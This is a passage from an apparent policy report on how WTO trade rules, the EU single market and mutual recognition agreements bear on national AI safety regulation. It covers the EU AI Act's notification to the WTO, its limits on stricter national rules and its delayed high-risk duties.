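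Figures from the Goods Council, the WTO body that oversees trade in goods generally, give a rough idea of how often such talks succeed. According to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026), members had reported 35 percent of the council's 241 trade concerns as fully or partly resolved. The TBT Committee's own rate may be higher, because governments tend to bring the council problems that a specialist committee has failed to settle.

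WTO members object to rules on digital products more often than to product rules in general. Azevedo searched the WTO's database and estimated that by July 2024 members had notified around 500 measures on digital products, including connected devices, drones, self-driving vehicles and medical software, and had raised 51 concerns about them. That is about one concern for every ten measures, compared with one for every 67 across all notifications. Azevedo sorted thousands of search results by hand, so the numbers are approximate, but the gap is too wide for sorting errors to explain.

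### The EU AI Act before the committee

The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021, about seven months after the European Commission proposed it. The notification described the draft as limited to the minimum requirements necessary to protect safety and fundamental rights.

China raised a concern in March 2022, asking the EU to narrow the definition of "AI system", which it considered too broad. It also asked the EU to drop a power that would let market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, see a system's source code. The EU replied that it had based the definition on the OECD's and kept it technology-neutral so that it would last. It said authorities could see source code only if they needed it to check a high-risk system and made a reasoned request. In November 2022 and during 2023, China questioned the Act's conformity assessment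 procedures and the size of its penalties. The EU answered that it had modelled the penalties on its data protection law.

The final Act kept the source-code power. The definition changed before adoption, but EU lawmakers had their own reasons to change it, and the OECD revised its definition during the same period, so it is hard to say whether China had any influence. The draft that the EU opened for comment in 2021 lacked the part of the Act that matters most for frontier models, the obligations for developers of general-purpose models. EU lawmakers added these during their negotiations.

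Other rules that affect AI have mostly reached the committee as rules for particular kinds of product. Azevedo lists the EU, the United States, Brazil, China, Mexico, Malaysia, South Korea and Japan as the most active in notifying digital measures. China also questioned the EU's draft cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, a concern listed in the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023).

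At its November 2026 meeting, the committee adopted guidelines on sharing information voluntarily through notifications. These could be useful for AI because many governments may doubt that their AI laws are technical regulations. Voluntary sharing might let them show a draft law to others without conceding that it is a technical regulation.

### Goods, services or neither

The TBT Agreement covers only goods. A measure counts as a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, sets that product's characteristics and is mandatory. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, argues that the EU AI Act meets all three conditions, because it covers products that use AI, sets requirements for them according to their risk and is binding. A South Korean trade official, 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, argues that the agreement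 fits AI less well, because AI has features of both goods and services and keeps changing, whereas the drafters had tangible products with stable properties in mind.

Even where the agreement clearly applies, its limit on retesting modified products may do little to restrict the testing of AI models. Under Article 5.2.7, when a manufacturer modifies an approved product, the authorities may check only what is necessary to be confident that it still meets the rules. For a scanner with a new casing, that might be a drop test. But retraining a model may change any of its behaviors, so a government could plausibly insist on repeating every test.

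In a 2014 dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body held that a rule about how a firm makes its product falls under the agreement only if the process has a sufficient connection to the product's characteristics. A later panel, hearing Malaysia's complaint about EU rules on palm oil in fuel, read "characteristics" broadly and accepted that being renewable is a characteristic of a fuel. By that reasoning, being high-risk might be a characteristic of an AI system. A requirement that a model refuse to help make nerve agents would qualify more easily, since it describes how the product behaves. But many laws on frontier models mainly require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. These duties concern the company's conduct rather than its product's characteristics, so they would probably fall outside even the broad reading.

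When a customer in Kenya uses a chatbot hosted in the United States, the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) fits better. Its obligations to open markets and treat foreign firms equally apply only in the sectors that each government has listed, and most of those lists date from the 1990s. GATS does not generally require governments to base rules on international standards. Azevedo notes that WTO members have not agreed on how their existing treaties apply to digital products, so the answers in this table are only the most plausible ones.

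| What the rule covers | Treaty that probably applies | What limits a strict national rule |
|---|---|---|
| A car, toy or scanner with AI inside | TBT Agreement | The necessity test and any international standard that fits |
| A model that customers download and run themselves | Unsettled | Depends on whether a panel treats the download as a good |
| A model that customers use over the internet | GATS | Mainly what the government promised for that sector |
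| How a developer runs its business | GATS where the rule affects foreign suppliers, otherwise possibly neither | Often very little |

Trade law therefore places fewer limits on strict safety rules for frontier models than on strict rules for toasters. But it also offers few existing ways to bring countries' AI rules closer together.

### Which AI standards could count

The most likely source of reference standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary technical standards. By August 2025 it had published 37 AI standards and had 47 in preparation. Those most relevant to safety laws are ISO/IEC 22989, which defines terms, ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for a company's AI management system. Outside auditors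 can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001.

Azevedo considers the committee's output to be largely guidelines, which leave governments a lot of discretion. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a lot of discretion too. To earn a certificate, a company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, assign responsibilities and keep records, but it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities to test for, set a result at which a developer must halt a release, or specify how well a developer must protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A certified developer could release a model that gives expert help with growing a pathogen, provided it had followed its own procedures.

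If a country required tests for that kind of help before a model went on sale, an exporter might object that ISO/IEC 42001 already exists. Under the sardines ruling, the exporter would have to prove that a standard without any such test achieves the country's objective, which looks very unlikely to succeed. Standards that require little therefore leave strict countries legally safe under Article 2.4. But those countries could not claim the presumption in Article 2.5 for their tests, because there is no international standard for the tests to match. A country that makes ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory can claim the presumption, provided the standard counts as relevant to the country's objective.

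The countries with the most advanced AI developers could probably write better tests among themselves, and faster than ISO, where a standard commonly takes about three years. Under the tuna ruling, however, tests written by an invitation-only club would not count as an international standard. The European standards for the AI Act have the same problem, because they come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, whose members are European. Even within Europe, participation takes effort, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps run the *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to draw more groups into the work. A floor drafted by a few countries would have no weight under trade law until an open organization adopted it.

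Formal openness is a modest requirement that does not ensure broad participation. In 2024 SC 42 had 40 participating members and 25 observers, with few from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Many governments could therefore be obliged to start from standards they had no part in writing.

### Enforcement without an appeals tribunal

The TBT rules depend on the WTO's dispute system for their force, and that system has lacked its top tier, the Appellate Body, for years. The United States has blocked new appointments, and the last member's term ended in 2020. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies, and the proposal failed for the 102nd time. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), American officials said that the Appellate Body had created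 rights and obligations that the members never agreed to, and cited 56 examples.

WTO panels still hear cases, but the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void." *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) recounts that a panel ruled in January 2026 against American tax credits that rewarded the use of domestic content. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed the ruling while refusing for the 95th time to let WTO members fill the Appellate Body's seats.

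Some members have set up a substitute, in which arbitrators from a pool of ten hear appeals between participating governments. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) gives its membership as 62, covering 60.4 percent of world trade. The EU, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Brazil belong to it, so if China turned its concerns about the AI Act into a formal complaint, it could get a binding result. The United States does not take part. If it won a panel ruling against the Act, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's vacant Appellate Body, and the United States could do the same if it lost a case over its own AI rules.

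The WTO's dispute system has not collapsed. Members started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels have largely followed the Appellate Body's earlier rulings, so the sardines and tuna decisions still guide governments that want to stay within the law. However, even some rulings that members had adopted were not implemented, and eight of these were on the agenda of the WTO's October 2026 dispute meeting, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

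The United States has meanwhile relied on its own trade law, imposing extra duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on most Brazilian goods after two investigations. In November 2026 it objected when Brazil asked for a WTO panel. A member can block such a request only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. But the United States could keep any ruling from taking effect by appealing it to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Governments that write strict AI rules for American developers probably have more to fear from duties like these than from a complaint under the TBT Agreement.

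## The European single market and the EU AI Act

Like the WTO's members, the countries of the European Union found that product rules written in good faith can keep foreign goods out. They went much further to address the problem, with a court that can set national rules aside and a legislature that can replace them with common ones. The AI Act, which came out of that system, mostly sets uniform rules but lets countries be stricter in a few cases.

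### A liqueur that was too weak

In September 1976 Rewe-Zentral, an import company in Cologne, asked the German spirits monopoly for permission to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 percent alcohol. The monopoly answered that Rewe needed no permission to import it but could not sell it in Germany, because German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 percent. Rewe sued, and a German court asked the European Court of Justice whether this minimum broke the treaty's ban on import restrictions.

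Germany pointed out that the minimum applied to German drinks too. It also claimed that people build up a tolerance to alcohol more easily with weak drinks than with strong ones, and that producers who used less alcohol gained an unfair advantage because tax made it the most expensive ingredient. The judges replied that German shops already sold plenty of weak drinks, that people mostly diluted the strong ones, and that labels could show the alcohol content.

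The Court of Justice's ruling in *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979) made the strong form of mutual recognition the default between member states, so a firm that lawfully makes and sells a product in one country may sell it in the others. The default applies only where the EU has no common rules, and even then a country may block a product when necessary to protect public health or consumers, keep trade fair or collect taxes. The court left the list of exceptions open and later added environmental protection.

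Germany's lawyers had raised the usual objection to the strong form, that the laxest country's rule becomes the rule for all, and the objection had some merit. Germany could have kept its 25 percent alcohol minimum for its own distillers, but they would have had to compete with French firms that paid less tax on each bottle.

The exceptions to mutual recognition hardly matter for a liqueur, since a label solves most of the problem. With gas boilers or cranes, the importing country often invokes them on safety grounds, the exporter sues, and a court has to decide. Mutual recognition on its own therefore works best for fairly harmless products, and member states needed common rules for dangerous ones.

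### The New Approach

Common rules were slow to write. Governments had to agree unanimously, and their directives went into so much technical detail that a single one could take more than a decade. When the court decided the Cassis case, the governments had still not approved a Commission proposal on alcohol from December 1976.

The Council of the European Communities, made up of national ministers, adopted a different method in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach*. Lawmakers set only essential requirements, mainly on safety, as CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains. Engineers at CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and its sister organizations then work out the details.

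EU law requires that a toy for a two-year-old have no parts on which a child could choke. Under the European toy standard, a part fails if it fits entirely inside a metal cylinder about 32 millimeters wide. A manufacturer doesn't have to use the standard, but if it does, the authorities in every member state must presume that the toy meets that requirement. A manufacturer may still sell a toy with a different design if it can prove in some other way that the toy is safe.

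For many riskier products the manufacturer also needs a certificate from a "notified body", a testing or certification organization that a national government has approved for the job. One certificate is valid throughout the EU market. According to the European Communities' *Guide to the implementation of directives based on the New Approach* (2000), the aim is to "limit public intervention to what is essential".

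The presumption resembles the safe harbor for Codex standards in the SPS Agreement, but here it accompanies a binding minimum. No manufacturer may sell a toy that fails the essential requirement, even in its home country. The requirement is usually a ceiling as well, since a country can't keep out a compliant toy by adding requirements. A country can only act against a particular product that turns out to be dangerous.

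### When certifiers compete for customers

Three directives brought medical devices under the New Approach in the 1990s. *EU MDD 93/42/EEC*, an engineering reference work, notes that this framework was originally meant to remove barriers to trade. Under these rules, the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system.

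PIP got its certificate and then filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. It never tested an implant or read the purchase records, which would have shown how little medical gel the company was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then perhaps 400,000 women around the world had the implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

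Manufacturers pay the notified bodies that check them and may choose any notified body in the EU, so a strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one. Certifiers can therefore compete by applying the rules loosely, even though governments have agreed on a common rule and can no longer compete by loosening it. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company with a dangerous hip implant, modeled on one that its maker had recalled, and found a certifier in Slovakia that was willing to approve it.

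PIP is less clear evidence of that kind of competition. TÜV Rheinland is a large and well-known firm, its client deceived it, and the rules required very little. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless there was evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The case does show that a certifier that depends on its client's goodwill and has no duty to look further can miss a crude fraud for a decade.

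The European Commission recommended unannounced visits in 2013, and a 2017 regulation made them compulsory, at least once every five years. Certifiers must also rotate their lead auditors, national and EU experts jointly inspect the certifiers, and independent panels review the clinical evidence for the riskiest implants. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier. Fewer certifiers qualified under the stricter rules, a queue built up, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

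### Floors, ceilings and gold-plating

Some EU laws set a minimum that member states can exceed. A 1999 directive on consumer goods gave buyers at least two years in which to hold the seller responsible for a defect. Sweden gave its buyers three years and Germany kept to two, so a seller with customers in both countries had to keep track of the difference.

The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices is a maximum harmonization law. It lists 31 practices that traders may never use, and national authorities have to judge any other practice case by case. Belgium had a general ban on combined offers, in which a trader makes one product or benefit depend on buying another. The oil company Total was giving Belgian drivers free breakdown cover when they bought enough fuel, and a competitor sued. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled against the Belgian ban because combined offers weren't on the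 list. Total could run the same promotion across Europe, and Belgium lost a protection its parliament had chosen.

Businesses often accuse governments of "gold-plating", which means adding national requirements when they turn an EU directive into national law. Sweden's extra year of guarantee would count. Under a minimum directive, gold-plating is legal and is the same thing as a local extension. The word implies waste, and sometimes it fits, as when officials add paperwork that no voter asked for and let people blame Brussels. But Swedes may want a longer guarantee and be willing to pay for it.

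### Asking permission to be stricter

Most single-market laws rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), under which governments representing a large majority can outvote the rest. Under paragraphs 4 to 9, a country that loses the vote or later changes its mind can apply for an exception to have a stricter rule than the common one.

The treaty makes it much easier for a country to keep an existing stricter rule than to introduce a new one. To keep one, the country must justify it on grounds such as public health, the environment or working conditions. To introduce one after the EU has acted, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or working conditions, and it must show a problem that is specific to that country and arose after the common rule. Public health is not a ground for a new rule, so a government that discovers a new health problem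 can only ask the Commission to consider changing the rule for everyone.

The country notifies the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject the national rule and must check that it isn't disguised protectionism. The Commission can take up to six more months if the case is complex and human health is not in danger. If it misses its deadline, the national rule is treated as approved. When it approves a national rule, it must immediately consider whether the EU should adapt the common rule. If a country abuses the procedure, the Commission or any other member state can take that country directly to the Court of Justice.

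Denmark tested this procedure over food additives. In 1995 an EU directive set common limits for nitrites, nitrates and sulphites. Nitrites and nitrates stop the bacteria that cause botulism from growing in meat, but they can also cause cancer. Sulphites preserve wine and dried fruit but can provoke severe reactions in people with asthma. Denmark considered the limits too lax and voted against the directive. After losing the vote, it asked to keep its own stricter rules. In 1999 the Commission refused, calling the Danish rules disproportionate.

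Denmark sued to overturn the Commission's refusal to authorise its rules on sulphites, nitrites and nitrates. The Court of Justice's *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003) describes the case as the first such challenge by a member state to reach a ruling. The court held that a country keeping an existing rule doesn't need new science. It may judge the risk to be greater than others do from the same uncertain evidence, as long as it proves that its rule protects people better and goes no further than necessary. Denmark won on nitrites and nitrates because the Commission had paid too little attention to a 1995 opinion in which the EU's scientific committee questioned the common limits. It lost on sulphites, where a 1994 opinion by the same committee supported the common limits.

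This is more favorable to a strict country than the beef hormones ruling was to the EU, though scientists' opinions still decided the outcome. The Danish objection also changed the common rule. According to a 2008 Commission decision on EUR-Lex, the EU took the judgment into account when it later capped the amount of nitrite that producers may add. Denmark still wanted a lower cap for most meat products, 60 milligrams per kilogram rather than the 150 the EU generally allows, and the Commission has approved it for a few years at a time.

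Six months after that victory, Denmark lost *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Denmark* (2003) at the Court of Justice, over a food rule the EU had not yet harmonized. Danish authorities allowed foreign foods with added vitamins only if the Danish population needed the nutrients. The court held that a lack of need could not by itself justify a ban, and that Denmark had to assess whether the added vitamins posed a risk.

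### The AI Act as a single-market law

The EU also adopted the AI Act mainly under Article 114. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run medical devices. It requires disclosure that some other systems are AI, and leaves most alone. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones must test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft.

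The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states in its opening recitals that some member states had begun to explore national AI rules and that differing rules could fragment the market. The recitals therefore state that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

That sentence applies to many more AI systems than the duties do. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the draft covered all AI systems, so member states could lose the power to regulate systems on which the EU itself imposed almost no requirements. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that displacing national rules is probably the law's main effect, and that the law deregulates far more than it regulates.

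Suppose a country wants safety tests for chatbots that act as a user's friend or romantic partner. The AI Act generally requires only that such a chatbot tell users they are talking to a machine. A national testing law would single out AI, pursue much the same goals as the Act and make it harder to sell a chatbot that complies with the Act, so a court would probably set it aside. A general law on protecting children online has a better chance of surviving, because the Act's recitals leave room for national laws that pursue other legitimate aims and aren't specific to AI. Italy's 2025 AI law, which requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, is somewhere between these two cases.

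| What a member state might want to do | Does the AI Act leave room? |
|---|---|
| Require extra tests from developers of hiring software | No |
| Set safety rules for companion chatbots | Probably not, if the rules single out AI |
| Give employees stronger rights over AI that their employer uses | Yes |
| Forbid the police to use live facial recognition | Yes |
| Make public bodies study an AI system's effects on people's rights more closely than the Act requires | Probably |
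| Regulate AI used only by its armed forces or intelligence services | Yes, the Act doesn't apply to it |

For worker protection, the EU AI Act sets a floor. Article 2(11), reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, allows member states to keep or introduce rules that are more favorable to workers when employers use AI. It also protects collective agreements. A country could, for instance, give works councils a veto over software that monitors staff.

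The Act bans police from using live biometric systems, such as facial recognition, to identify people in public places, except for a short list of purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. Even those exceptions apply only in countries whose own laws authorize them, so the full ban is the default. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, adds that countries can extend the ban to private companies and restrict or ban the use of such systems on recorded footage.

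A public authority must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using many kinds of high-risk system. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that this duty is only a minimum, whereas the duties of developers are fully harmonized. The reasoning is that a city hasn't kept a welfare-fraud detector off the market if it examines the product more thoroughly than required and then decides not to buy it. If courts accept this, governments could be stricter as buyers than they are allowed to be as regulators, which would matter most for systems that mainly governments buy.

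None of these openings helps a country that wants tougher rules for frontier models. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Under Article 114, Denmark could defend its nitrite limits because it already had them when the EU acted, but hardly any member state had rules for frontier models in 2024. A new national rule would have to address a problem specific to that country, and a model that helps criminals carry out cyberattacks is about as dangerous in one member state as in another. An EU government that thinks the frontier rules are too weak has to persuade the others to change them.

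The case for accepting this is partly about power over foreign firms. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that companies are more likely to adopt a European rule worldwide if it is uniform across the bloc, because it then covers a larger market. Its counterexample is European food standards, which have not spread in this way, partly because they differ between member states and partly because European preferences are unusual. By that logic, each local extension within a bloc slightly weakens the bloc's influence over foreign firms.

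### Postponing the high-risk rules

The AI Act relies on the New Approach's division of labor. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leaves it to European standards to define this for each kind of system. The developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems then check their own compliance. Outside certifiers assess only some biometric systems and AI in products that already need a certifier. The AI Act therefore depends less on certifiers than the medical device rules do, but only because it relies more on developers to check themselves.

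CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards, and many governments were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the law and approve certifiers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found both problems before the high-risk duties took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start those duties once standards or other guidance were available, or on a final date if they were not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that condition and set fixed dates.

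| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Supporters of the delay argued that firms could not sensibly comply with requirements nobody had spelled out. A company that built its testing around a guess might have had to redo it when the standard appeared. Authorities in 27 countries might also have guessed differently, bringing back the fragmentation the law was meant to prevent. Small firms would have suffered most. Many business leaders also wanted relief from rules they thought put Europe behind the United States and China. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. It is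 less clear how far that competition makes the delay a case of undercutting.

One objection to the delay is that the standards are voluntary. Developers could have met the legal requirements in their own way, and the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late. Another is that the delay rewards the governments and standard-writers who caused it and makes the next deadline less credible. Job applicants also have to wait 16 months longer for the protections lawmakers promised them.

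The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. A developer that sells even one copy of a type of system before the start date can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can therefore be exempt while an identical one launched in January 2028 is not, which gives companies a reason to launch early. The effect depends on what counts as a significant change, since developers update most AI software often. A strict reading would end many of these exemptions within a year or two.

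On balance, the argument for some delay was fairly strong, because duties without standards or supervisors would have protected few people. The argument for keeping the exemption for older systems was much weaker, because lawmakers could have moved the start date and still required those systems to comply by, say, the end of 2028.

The amendment left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment also raised the floor in one place, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. It gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which leaves less to the national authorities that had been slow to start.

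The amendment also applies equivalence within the EU's own rules. If the rules for a product such as a medical device already give as much protection as a duty in the AI Act, the Commission can limit that duty, provided overall protection doesn't fall. It has until August 2027 to specify the cases. AI in machinery moves almost entirely to the machinery rules, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by August 2028. A global floor could do the same for countries that already regulate AI through other laws, but someone would have to decide what counts as equivalent, as the Commission does in the EU.

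### What the EU has that the world lacks

A single liqueur importer, Rewe, was able to change the law for every member state because it could sue in a German court that had to follow the Court of Justice's ruling. At the WTO, France would have had to bring the case itself, and few governments would start a trade dispute over blackcurrant liqueur. China can question the AI Act in a WTO committee, but a Chinese developer can't bring a WTO case against it. Private litigants find far more violations than diplomats do, so a treaty that doesn't let them sue needs another way to detect breaches.

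The Commission can also sue member states, as it did in the Danish vitamins case, and the court can fine those that disobey. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the independence of its judges. Poland refused, and the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds Poland was due to receive. No international AI body gives governments enough money to enforce its rules by withholding it.

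Majority voting may be the hardest part to copy. Until 1987 each government could veto common product rules. The treaty reform that ended the veto for most single-market laws also let countries keep stricter national rules, a right now in Article 114(4). This was largely to reassure countries such as Denmark that the majority could not force them to lower their standards. Without majority voting, a global floor can be only as high as the most reluctant signatory accepts, although a smaller group of willing countries could set a higher one for themselves. The countries that care most about safety would have good reason to stay out of a majority-vote system that did not let them be stricter.

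Some parts of the single-market model depend less on EU institutions. Countries could agree on short essential requirements for frontier models, let engineers write the tests, and presume that a developer who passes them has complied. They could also copy the Article 114 procedure, including its six-month limit and automatic approval if no decision is made in time, though they would need a body that everyone trusted to judge the applications. Adopting the rules still tends to require similar institutions. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow most single-market rules without belonging to the EU, and they had to set up their own court and surveillance authority to do so.

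Strong institutions don't guarantee that governments meet their obligations. Many member states failed to set up their AI authorities in time. The Commission could have sued them, but such cases usually take years, and the EU changed the date for everyone.

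## Mutual recognition agreements between countries

The EU made mutual recognition the default for goods like Cassis de Dijon and had a court to enforce it. Countries without a common court have to negotiate agreements, and most of these are narrow. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) counts more than 130, nearly all limited to conformity assessment. To accept an American laboratory's test of a radio under such an agreement, the EU only needs to trust that the laboratory is competent and knows what European law requires.

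Accepting another country's rules takes far more trust. The importing country stops applying its own rules to the goods, so it has to believe that the foreign rules protect people about as well as its own do, that the foreign government enforces them, and that it won't quietly loosen them later. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes recognition as always "managed", because governments attach conditions to it and first judge, often politically, whether the two systems are compatible.

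Critics fear that recognition without a shared minimum rewards the most lenient certifier. Suppose country A's safety test costs a developer 5, and country B's shorter test, which repeats part of A's, costs 2. Testing for both countries costs 7. If A starts accepting B's test in place of its own, the developer tests only in B and saves 5. Of that saving, 2 comes from removing duplicate checks and 3 from dropping checks that are no longer done anywhere. If A instead accepts results from B's laboratories but requires them to run A's full test, those checks are skipped only if the laboratories are careless.

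### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, after four years of negotiation. Chief executives on both sides had lobbied for it, and some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* covered only conformity assessment, and its preamble required recognition to give as much assurance as each side's own procedures. Each of the six annexes began with a trial period for building confidence.

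| Annex | Planned trial period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never started |
| Medical devices | 3 years | Defunct in 2003, after a two-year extension |
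| Drug factory inspections | 3 years | Never fully implemented; the two sides replaced it in 2017 |

Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's electrical noise disturbs other devices) were the easy cases because manufacturers already sold worldwide and increasingly worked to international standards. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 testing and certification bodies for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. But the EU was starting to let manufacturers in these sectors declare their own compliance, so American exporters soon had little need for the agreement.

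The boat annex worked in principle, but American builders mostly kept using the European certifiers they already knew. It lapsed after the EU added noise and emissions limits to its boat rules, because the annex covered only safety.

The electrical safety annex failed because the EU and the United States disagreed over who would check the laboratories. In the EU, makers of low-voltage products could declare their own compliance. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA required its own review and approval, so European exporters had the most to gain from the annex. Under its terms, European authorities would choose the European laboratories and OSHA would rely on those authorities for site visits. The EU then passed on applications from 15 member states without much review, largely in languages other than English. OSHA insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, began charging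 for this in October 2000, and rejected several applications as incomplete or untranslated. The European Commission considered this a breach of the agreement and had a good case under the text, but OSHA had reason to doubt that anyone had checked the laboratories, given how little the applications had been reviewed.

Mutual recognition was even harder for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controlled market entry itself, whereas European manufacturers declared that their lower-risk devices complied with the rules and paid private notified bodies to check the others. The annex left out high-risk devices, but the FDA would not give up control over the low-risk ones either. The breast implant fraud at PIP, uncovered in 2010, suggests that the FDA's caution about European certifiers was reasonable.

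The regulators' incentives explain much of this resistance. Trade officials negotiated the agreement and could take credit for extra exports, but OSHA and the FDA would have taken the blame for an electrocution or a faulty device. The FDA also complained that it got too little money for the extra work. One FDA official said the agency would not compromise on health for "balance of trade purposes".

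According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the annexes that worked covered only about a fifth of the 1995 trade in the sectors concerned, excluding boats. In 2004 the Commission decided to pursue agreements of this kind only if the two sides had aligned their rules first. That year the EU and the United States signed a separate agreement on 49 types of marine equipment, which was relatively easy to conclude because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Marine equipment includes life-saving and firefighting gear, so low stakes can't explain why this agreement was easier.

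### Drug factory inspections after 2017

Under the 1998 annex on medicines, the United States and the EU were to accept each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA had three years to assess the inspectorates of 15 EU countries and didn't finish. Canada, which had a similar agreement with the EU, assessed the same 15 in less time, so the task was feasible for a regulator that wanted to do it.

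The FDA later had a reason to want mutual recognition, because drug manufacturing had spread around the world and an inspector sent to a well-run factory in Germany was unavailable for one in India or China. In 2012, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to rely on foreign inspections. *US-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (Cruse, 2017), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the goal as moving scarce resources to higher-risk areas.

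From May 2014 the EU and the US audited each other's inspection systems. According to the Pink Sheet's *EU, US Finally Agree On Mutual Recognition Of GMP Inspections*, the EU invited the FDA to observe the audits that European inspectorates already carried out on one another. In June 2017 the EU accepted the FDA as equivalent. That November the FDA accepted eight European inspectorates, the first foreign ones it had recognized, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) noted in *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*. The FDA then approved the others as it finished assessing them, including Germany in June 2019 and finally Slovakia that July.

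The agreement has since expanded. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) reports that the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary medicine regulators in May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in third countries, case by case. The agreement still excludes vaccines and plasma products for people, and both sides keep the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory.

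The US and the EU were already checking drug factories against comparable manufacturing standards, so they had something close to a shared minimum. They also tested whether each inspectorate applied those standards well, a step the 1998 negotiators had left until after signing. The testing took the FDA five years, even though the two sides had been discussing drug inspections since about 1990.

### Australia and New Zealand

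Australia and New Zealand accept each other's rules under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, which their heads of government signed in 1996. A Sydney shop can sell a ladder that meets only New Zealand's requirements, without changing it or getting a permit. If an inspector prosecutes, the shop can use the arrangement as a defense, according to *Information for New Zealand Policy Advisors*, a guide from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE). Local laws on how goods are sold or used still apply.

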